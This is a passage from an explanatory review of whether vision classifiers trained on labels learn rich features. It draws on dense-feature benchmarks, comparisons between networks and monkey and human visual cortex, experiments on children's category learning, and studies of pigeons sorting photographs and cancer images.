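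Networks trained to match pictures to captions can also classify well without segmenting well. *Text-Conditional JEPA for Learning Semantically Rich Visual Representations* (2026) trained networks to predict the representations of hidden parts of a picture with the help of a caption. On ADE20k, a segmentation test scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions, the method beat SigLIP 2, which matches whole pictures to captions, by 16.6 points. SigLIP 2 had learned from a much larger collection, but the new method matched or beat it at classification when trained on ImageNet21k. The segmentation gap probably comes from differences in how the two methods train the network on each part of the picture.

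Extra data didn't make up for this difference. The method's best score on ADE20k was 42.1, compared with 41.8 for DINOv2 and 40.3 for a self-supervised network trained on 75 times as many images.

DINOv3 is the best-known recent model for dense tasks. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) reports that the model's frozen dense features are much better than those of earlier models trained without labels or with weak labels such as captions. The model also outperformed specialized systems on a broad range of tasks without fine-tuning.

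Self-supervised training also has a trade-off, because features for small patches of the picture get worse when training continues for a long time. DINOv3 counters this with Gram anchoring, which records how similar the patches' features are to one another in an earlier version of the network and penalizes later versions that depart from that pattern. The features themselves can still change as long as the similarities stay much the same.

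*The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested what information this method preserves. A medium-sized transformer trained with a variant that started from an older DINO model became much better at matching corresponding parts of different views, but probes for visual details such as colour gave mixed results. In a larger transformer, such details became easier to extract from the deep layers with probes, but matching did not consistently improve. Even dense features, like tightly clustered classes, can therefore be good for one purpose and poor for another.

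None of this isolates the effect of labels on dense features. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), DINOv3 trained on 1.689 billion pictures from public Instagram posts, about 1,300 times as many as in ImageNet's usual training set, and its smaller versions learned from a model with 7 billion weights. If one of these smaller versions beats an ImageNet classifier at estimating depth, the reason could be any of the pictures, the larger model or the lack of labels. A fair test would be to train the same architecture on the same pictures with and without labels, then fit the same probes for segmentation and depth.

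## Comparisons with brains, people and trained animals

People and other animals recognize objects in new settings, usually with little instruction, so their visual systems offer another standard for judging a classifier's features. Some researchers compare a network's activity with brain recordings, and others compare its choices with people's. Experiments on pigeons are the most relevant to the dispute about training, because the birds are taught only through food rewards.

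Resemblance between two systems is evidence that they share some structure, but it isn't what makes a representation rich. A network could represent satellite images in great detail in a way no brain does, or it could closely match a brain area that responds mainly to edges.

### Matching a network's activity to a brain's

In primates, visual signals pass through a series of brain areas called the ventral stream. The first, V1, responds mainly to edges. A middle area, V4, supplies most of the input to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, where activity differs clearly between kinds of object. Researchers record this activity in monkeys with electrodes, and in people with fMRI, a brain scan that tracks blood oxygen.

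A unit in a network has no obvious counterpart in a brain, so researchers can't compare the two systems unit by unit. Representational similarity analysis instead compares how the two systems respond to pairs of pictures. For each pair, researchers measure how much the patterns of brain activity produced by the two pictures differ, usually as one minus their correlation, and do the same for the network. They then rank the pairs by difference in each system and check whether the order is the same.

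| Pair of pictures | Difference in the brain | In network 1 | In network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow and horse | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Horse and freight car | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Cow and freight car | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In this made-up example, network 1 ranks the pairs exactly as the brain does, so its rank correlation is 1. Network 2 represents a horse as more like a freight car than like a cow, and its rank correlation is 0.5.

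The other common method is fitted prediction. Researchers record a neuron's response to many pictures and find the weighted sum of the network's activities that matches it best. They then use the same weights to predict the neuron's response to new pictures. Because a neuron responds slightly differently each time the same picture is shown, they score the prediction only against the repeatable part of the variation in its responses. If 60 per cent of the variation is repeatable and the prediction accounts for 30 per cent of all the variation, the score is 50 per cent.

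Fitted prediction is a linear probe with a neuron's response in place of a label, and it has the same weakness. Suppose a group of neurons responds only to a cow's outline, and a network represents grass with a number g and the outline with a number s. Fitted prediction can give g a weight of zero and predict the neurons perfectly from s. Similarity analysis without fitting counts both numbers. The network represents a cow on grass and a cow on sand differently, but the neurons respond to both in the same way, so the network scores as less similar to the brain. Neither method shows whether the network uses the outline to classify the image.

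### The 2014 results

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded activity at 168 sites in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex while the monkeys viewed 5,760 images. The images showed objects from eight categories, such as animals, boats and chairs, on randomly chosen backgrounds. The researchers also ran the images through thousands of small convolutional networks with random weights. These networks differed in 57 settings, including the number of layers and how much of the image each unit covered.

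Networks whose activity was more useful for telling the categories apart also predicted IT better. The correlation was 0.55 when the researchers chose the settings at random and 0.78 when a search program chose them to improve categorization. The researchers then used a similar search, on different objects, to build a larger network. Its last layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the repeatable variation in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model.

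They also calculated how well a hypothetical model would do if it were given only each picture's category. It predicted IT responses significantly less well than the network did, so the categories alone could not explain the network's match to the brain. This is good evidence that selecting networks for categorization can favour features with more detail than the labels. It is less direct evidence about ordinary label training, because they used the labels to guide a search over architectures.

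In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) examined AlexNet, a network trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet pictures. They used similarity analysis to compare 37 model representations with human and monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex. AlexNet's later layers matched human IT best. None of the models that didn't use labels grouped human and animal faces together, as IT does, or clearly separated animate from inanimate things.

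AlexNet didn't fully match IT, because IT separates broad categories more strongly. The researchers therefore trained classifiers on AlexNet's features to make three extra distinctions: animate or inanimate, face or not, and body or not. After they added these and reweighted the layers, the model matched IT as closely as the noise in the scans allowed. This fits Mehta and Bonner's later finding that networks trained on only eight broad classes can match the higher visual areas well.

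The comparison in the 2014 paper can't show that labels made the difference, although the paper's title suggests they did. The models without labels were mostly hand-designed features and earlier models of the visual system, so they differed from AlexNet in much more than the lack of labels.

### Brain-like features without labels

Better self-supervised methods soon removed most of the apparent advantage of labels. Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks trained by contrastive methods without labels predicted activity in several areas of the ventral stream at least as well as the best label-trained networks. In 2025 Joséphine Raugel and colleagues trained versions of DINOv3 that differed in size, amount of training and type of picture. All three factors affected how closely the networks' activity resembled human brain activity, and the closest match came from the largest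 networks trained on the most pictures of the kind people usually see.

In Mehta and Bonner's comparison with brain recordings, an untrained network matched people's early visual areas about as well as trained networks did, and it matched the monkeys' V1 better than the trained ones did. A classifier's early layers may therefore resemble V1 because of its convolutional architecture rather than its training.

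Differences between architectures matter less after fitting. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, Storrs and colleagues (2021) found that all the tested architectures predicted human IT about equally well once trained and fitted. They suggest that the networks' shared structure, many layers of filters that each cover a small area, matters more than their differences.

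A network can learn to predict activity in higher visual areas without being trained on any object task. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity and functional specialization* describes networks trained only to reproduce fMRI activity in areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies, words or scenes. On new images, these networks predicted this activity about as well as the best networks trained on other tasks.

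Training on labels is therefore one of several ways to learn features that predict brain activity. The match with the brain is evidence that classifiers trained on labels learn more than crude associations.

### Prediction for the wrong reasons

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made the best-known objection to this research in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). They argued that a network can predict brain activity well even if it processes images very differently from the brain, because the properties of objects vary together in ordinary pictures. A network that relies on texture can predict activity in a brain that relies on shape if shape and texture usually go together.

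Suppose a neuron responds only to shape and a network's unit responds only to texture. If shape and texture are correlated at 0.9 across the test pictures, the unit predicts 81 per cent of the variation in the neuron's response. If an experimenter repaints the pictures so that texture is no longer correlated with shape, the unit predicts none of it. The high first score could suggest that the unit and the neuron respond to the same feature, and testing more photographs of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

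Bowers and colleagues therefore wanted more experiments that change one property at a time, as psychologists do, and argued that networks explain very few of the results of such experiments. Kato, He and colleagues later found a weakness with silhouettes in more than 200 networks, which supports this concern.

Yamins and colleagues had guarded against one version of the problem by choosing the backgrounds at random, so the scenery gave no clue to the object. But each object still had both its shape and its surface, so their result doesn't show which of the two accounts for the similarity between the network and the neurons.

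A second difficulty is that networks with different internal structures can predict the same recordings. In label-trained networks, early layers best match early visual areas and later layers best match later ones. To test whether predicting brain activity requires this hierarchy, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on fMRI activity in the areas from V1 to V4. One network predicted all four areas through a single chain of layers, and another had a separate branch for each area. The branched network predicted the activity accurately without learning the hierarchy.

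Supporters of neural networks gave two main replies. Tal Golan and colleagues answered that networks are a language for stating hypotheses about vision, so the failure of one network doesn't refute the approach. James DiCarlo and colleagues objected that Bowers and colleagues had offered no alternative model that could take in any picture and predict a response, and proposed adding more experiments to shared tests to test every model against the same evidence.

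Both are good reasons to keep building such models, but neither shows that a model with a high prediction score sees the way the brain does. Researchers who use networks to study the brain often accept this. For example, *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity and functional specialization* uses prediction only to check that its networks work, and uses other methods to find out what they respond to.

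### Children learning from a few labels

Experiments on learning can show differences that a single similarity score would miss. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught the same invented categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a ResNet-18. Each category depended on size, shape or pattern. A child saw six pairs of objects, for six seconds each, and heard labels for one, three or all six pairs. The experimenter called both objects in a labelled pair "modis", for example, and said only "Look at these!" for the other pairs. The child then had to find the modis among 12 new objects.

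Some categories had well-aligned pairs, which made the relevant feature easy to isolate. For example, two objects from different categories differed only in that feature. In poorly aligned pairs, other features also varied or were misleading. The table shows the percentage correct.

| Feature and pairs | Children, one label | Children, six labels | Network, one label | Network, six labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
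| Shape, well aligned | 100 | 96 | 53 | 80 |
| Shape, poorly aligned | 79 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Pattern, well aligned | 100 | 100 | 68 | 90 |
| Pattern, poorly aligned | 81 | 82 | 72 | 93 |
| Size, well aligned | 69 | 100 | 91 | 90 |
| Size, poorly aligned | 56 | 48 | 100 | 100 |

Children found shape easy and size hard, while the reverse was true of the network. Extra labels made no reliable difference to the children overall, but they helped the network with patterns, and with shape when the pairs were well aligned. An average over all the conditions would have hidden most of this, and Qiu and Leong argue that researchers should compare how results vary across conditions instead of overall accuracy.

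The children's training differed from the network's more than the design suggests. On unlabelled pairs, the network still received a signal indicating whether the two objects were of the same kind, but the children did not. The scores may also measure different things. Qiu and Leong describe the children's score as how many of the six category members they identified, so a child who called everything a modi would have scored 100 per cent. The network's score also counted objects outside the category.

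Most importantly, the children had years of experience with objects, while the network apparently had no training before the task. The experiment shows which features a convolutional network picks up easily from a few pictures, but not whether a classifier already trained on a million labels would learn shapes as quickly as a child.

### Gifts for dinosaurs

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, used 86 previously trained networks. The researchers asked 91 people to deliver pictures of objects to one of two dinosaurs with different tastes. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. Each person made 120 deliveries, learned after each one whether it was right, and never saw the same picture twice. Another 82 people chose between two pictures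 at a time and earned points based on similar properties.

To compare a network with a person, the researchers froze the network and fitted a simple readout to the pictures the person had seen so far. They then tested how well the readout's answer for the next picture predicted the person's choice. The network therefore had to supply features that made a person's rule easy to learn.

Nearly all the networks predicted people's choices better than chance. CLIP models, which are trained on captions, took the first seven places in the dinosaur task and the first six in the points task. One large transformer trained on ImageNet labels predicted choices better than the properties the researchers had used to define the tasks did. Other label-trained networks and the self-supervised ones were scattered through the rest of the ranking. Apart from the CLIP models' lead, the type of training signal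 was therefore a poor guide to a network's place.

CLIP's huge training sets explain part of that lead, since networks trained on more pictures generally predicted people's behavior better. But when Demircan and colleagues compared models of the same size trained on the same collection, CLIP still beat the self-supervised method SimCLR. They point out that a caption adds information missing from a second copy of the picture. They had no matching network trained on class labels, so we can't tell from this experiment how well one trained on that collection would have predicted people's behavior.

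Networks that separated object classes more sharply also predicted people's responses slightly better, even though Kornblith and colleagues found that sharp separation made frozen features less useful for new tasks. The results probably differ because telling 196 car models apart requires fine distinctions within a class, while telling whether something is metal doesn't.

The hidden properties came from earlier human judgements of similarity, so the tasks favoured networks that organize objects as people do. A network with equally detailed features arranged differently could have scored lower.

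### What networks miss in the human hierarchy

People's concepts form nested categories, such as dalmatian, dog, animal and living thing, and people can judge similarity at any of these levels. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues argued that vision networks don't capture all of these levels. For instance, a network may represent two breeds of dog as alike without representing dogs and fish as closer to each other than to lorries.

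This is partly to be expected from training on ordinary labels, which treat every wrong answer as equally wrong. But Muttenthaler and colleagues found the problem in networks trained without class labels too, so the labels can't be the only cause.

To fix this, the researchers trained a teacher model to imitate human judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They used the teacher to label many new combinations of pictures, then trained existing networks to match those labels. Afterwards, the networks matched people better at several levels of abstraction and did better on some standard tests of learning from few examples and coping with changed conditions. If retraining on similarity judgements can repair a network's broad categories, the network probably already had much of the necessary information but had arranged it badly.

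The benefit may not extend to every task. Demircan and colleagues tested an earlier method from Muttenthaler's group, which adjusts the broad arrangement of a representation while trying to preserve its local arrangement. The method improved accuracy on average in their two tasks but didn't consistently make networks better at predicting people's choices.

### Pigeons that sort photographs

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland rewarded pigeons with food for pecking a key when a photograph contained a person, but not when it didn't. The people varied in number, clothing, position and distance, and some were partly hidden. The birds learned quickly and responded correctly to photographs they had never seen.

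Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, extended this to trees, water and one particular woman. They used between 1,600 and 1,840 photographs for each, including some of small puddles and of trees at the edge of the frame. After about 75 daily sessions, they tested the birds on 800 new photographs per category. They measured how often a bird pecked faster at a random picture from the category than at a random picture outside it, the same kind of score Zech and colleagues used for their pneumonia classifier. The birds averaged 85 per cent for trees and 79 per cent each for water and the woman, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The birds did about as well on new pictures as on familiar ones.

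Herrnstein and colleagues argued that their results counted against the theory that a pigeon learns a few elements common to all trees. The birds accepted trees that weren't green or leafy, and rejected a stalk of celery that was both. The researchers looked through hundreds of the pictures and could not list any common elements. They concluded that the birds used loose clusters of features, none of them necessary or sufficient, and that evolution had narrowed the range of categories a pigeon is likely to infer. A category for one particular woman could hardly be innate, so whatever the birds had inherited must have been more general.

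The failure to find a list of features is less persuasive now than it was in 1976, when the researchers doubted that anyone could instruct a machine to recognize acorns or cats. Nobody can write down a short list of what ResNet-50 uses either. Yet BagNets can classify many photographs by combining evidence from large numbers of tiny patches. A bird could also combine many local cues that no person would think to list.

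### Pigeons and cancer images

In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) used a procedure even closer to the training of a classifier. A pigeon saw a medical image and pecked one of two coloured buttons, one for each class. It got food if it chose correctly, and otherwise saw the same image again until it did. Because there were only two buttons, this feedback gave the bird as much information as a label.

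In the first task, each bird learned from 24 images of breast tissue, half of them malignant, at one magnification. The researchers then mixed in 24 new images. The birds got food for either choice on the new images, so they could not learn the answers during the test. The table shows accuracy on the first day of testing. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Task | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
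| Malignant or harmless breast tissue | 87% | 85% |
| Tiny calcium deposits in X-rays, present or absent | 83% | 69% |
| Malignant or harmless masses in X-rays | 71% | 50% |

The birds had evidently learned something general about the tissue. Their accuracy on new images of the calcium deposits was lower but still above chance, averaging 72 per cent over the next four days.

The birds did much worse on the masses, which are also difficult for radiologists. They needed 80 days of training instead of about 15, and one never did better than chance. Even the best two did not reliably succeed on new images, so Levenson and colleagues concluded that they had memorized the old ones. With the same kind of reward, the same animals could therefore learn a general rule or memorize, depending on the pictures. Networks trained on random labels also succeed in training and then fail on new images.

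Colour was one of the cues the birds used. When the researchers gave all the tissue images the same hue and similar brightness, a new group of birds still learned to sort them, but did worse on new images than the birds trained in full colour. The new group must have used texture or the arrangement of cells.

### A concept, or similarity to stored pictures?

A bird that succeeds with new pictures might have learned what the members of a category have in common, which many researchers would call a concept. Or it might have stored individual pictures, or pieces of them, and responded to each new picture according to its similarity to the old ones. Chase and Heinemann, in *Exemplar Memory and Discrimination*, present a theory of the second kind, in which memory holds specific instances of past events. Levenson and colleagues report that pigeons can remember more than 1,800 images, so they have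 the capacity for this.

New photographs of trees usually resemble old ones, so both explanations predict success on the ordinary test. *Mechanisms of object recognition* (Soto and Wasserman, 2014) reviews several experiments that go beyond that test.

One way to test whether pigeons simply memorize photographs is to assign the photographs to groups at random, so that each group mixes cats, cars and flowers. Pigeons can learn these groups, but more slowly than real categories. If they only memorized individual pictures, the two tasks would be equally hard, so they must have perceived the members of a real category as alike. This doesn't show whether they learned a concept or a collection of shared cues.

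In a related test, pigeons had to learn which of four buttons went with each picture. Two buttons were for pictures from one category and two were for pictures from another. Choosing at random would earn food 25 per cent of the time, and knowing only the category would earn it 50 per cent of the time. The birds could earn the most food by memorizing every picture, but they learned the categories first, which earned them less, and learned the individual pictures only later.

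Researchers can change a photograph's background to test which part of the image an animal responds to. In 1983 Greene trained pigeons to recognize a particular person, then added that person to scenes that had never brought food. The birds mostly kept treating the scenes as unrewarded, relying on the background much as the cow detector relies on the grass. Edwards and Honig later used pairs of photographs showing the same scene with and without people, which made the background useless as a cue. According to Soto and Wasserman, pigeons rewarded for responding to people learned quickly, while those rewarded for responding to the empty scenes learned as slowly as if the photographs had been grouped at random.

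Another experiment in the review placed people on backgrounds that had previously appeared without them. Birds rewarded for pictures of people still pecked, so they were responding to the person. Birds rewarded for pictures without people showed no clear preference. The same four pigeons could also sort familiar photographs after the experimenters had cut them into 256 tiny squares and shuffled the squares, which left few recognizable faces or limbs. They did much worse with shuffled new photographs. They had apparently learned both a general cue for people and many small details of particular pictures.

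Pigeons can learn to peck the same button for two groups of pictures that look very different, such as people and flowers. If they then learn a new response to one group, they often transfer it to the other without further training. Visual similarity can't explain this. Soto and Wasserman take it as evidence that the birds form a more abstract representation, shared by everything linked to the same response. Training on labels could similarly lead a classifier to form similar representations of pictures that have little in common except their class.

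### The case for association

Edward Wasserman, who worked on many of these experiments, thinks researchers underrate association. In the University of Iowa's *Using associative learning, in some ways a pigeon's peck can mirror high tech*, he complains that people admire what AI does with a learning procedure much like the pigeon's, but that in animals the procedure "is discounted as rigid and unsophisticated". In *Resolving the associative learning paradox by category learning in pigeons* (2023), Wasserman, Kain and O'Donoghue gave pigeons a sorting task that more sophisticated learners can fail. They argue that the pigeons succeeded by association, and that their lack of higher-level thinking may even have helped them.

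A person who looks for a simple rule can waste time when there isn't one. The review *Categorization: The View from Animal Cognition* describes an experiment in which pigeons learned to categorize discs whose stripes differed in width and tilt. The pigeons learned equally fast whether the category depended on one of these properties or on both.

Turner and Wasserman (2023), in *The Pigeon as a machine*, then built a simple associative model and gave it the same tasks as the birds. The model's choices closely fitted the pigeons', so association may be enough to explain how pigeons learn complicated categories. The objection from Bowers and colleagues applies here too, because a close fit doesn't prove that pigeons and the model work in the same way. But the result shows that an associative learner can learn such categories, and it supports Rothschild's view that a simple learning process can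 produce sophisticated behaviour.

Association does seem to have limits in pigeons. *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* used a test in which two items together always have the opposite outcome to each item alone. For example, A and B each predict food, but A and B together do not. The learner also finds out that I and J each predict food, and is then shown them together for the first time. A learner that generalizes by similarity will expect food, while one that applies the rule of opposites will not. People could apply the rule, but pigeons and rats generalized by similarity. None of the photograph-sorting experiments required a rule like this, so a pigeon's success with trees or tumours can't show that it has learned one.

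### What the reward changed in the pigeon

The comparison with classifiers is also weak because the learning may happen in a different place. Soto and Wasserman suggest that reward may leave a pigeon's visual representations largely unchanged and instead alter how later brain areas select from them. This would be like refitting a readout on a network's frozen features.

Levenson's pigeons learned fast enough to make it plausible that they were learning a new readout of visual features they already had. They reached 85 per cent accuracy on breast tissue after 15 days of 144 trials, or 2,160 trials, not counting repeats after mistakes, and had only 24 different images to learn from. A network starting from random weights would be unlikely to develop general visual features from so few images, but a new readout of good features could be learned from little data, as one was for Waterbirds with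 532 balanced images.

Pigeons trained with rewards to tell malignant from harmless tissue may be using visual features they already had. If so, they show how much a very simple training signal can do once rich features exist. Those features would have come from evolution and a lifetime of looking at things, without labelled photographs. To test whether reward also builds features, an experimenter could record activity in a pigeon's visual areas before and after training and check whether the patterns for malignant and harmless tissue had become more distinct.
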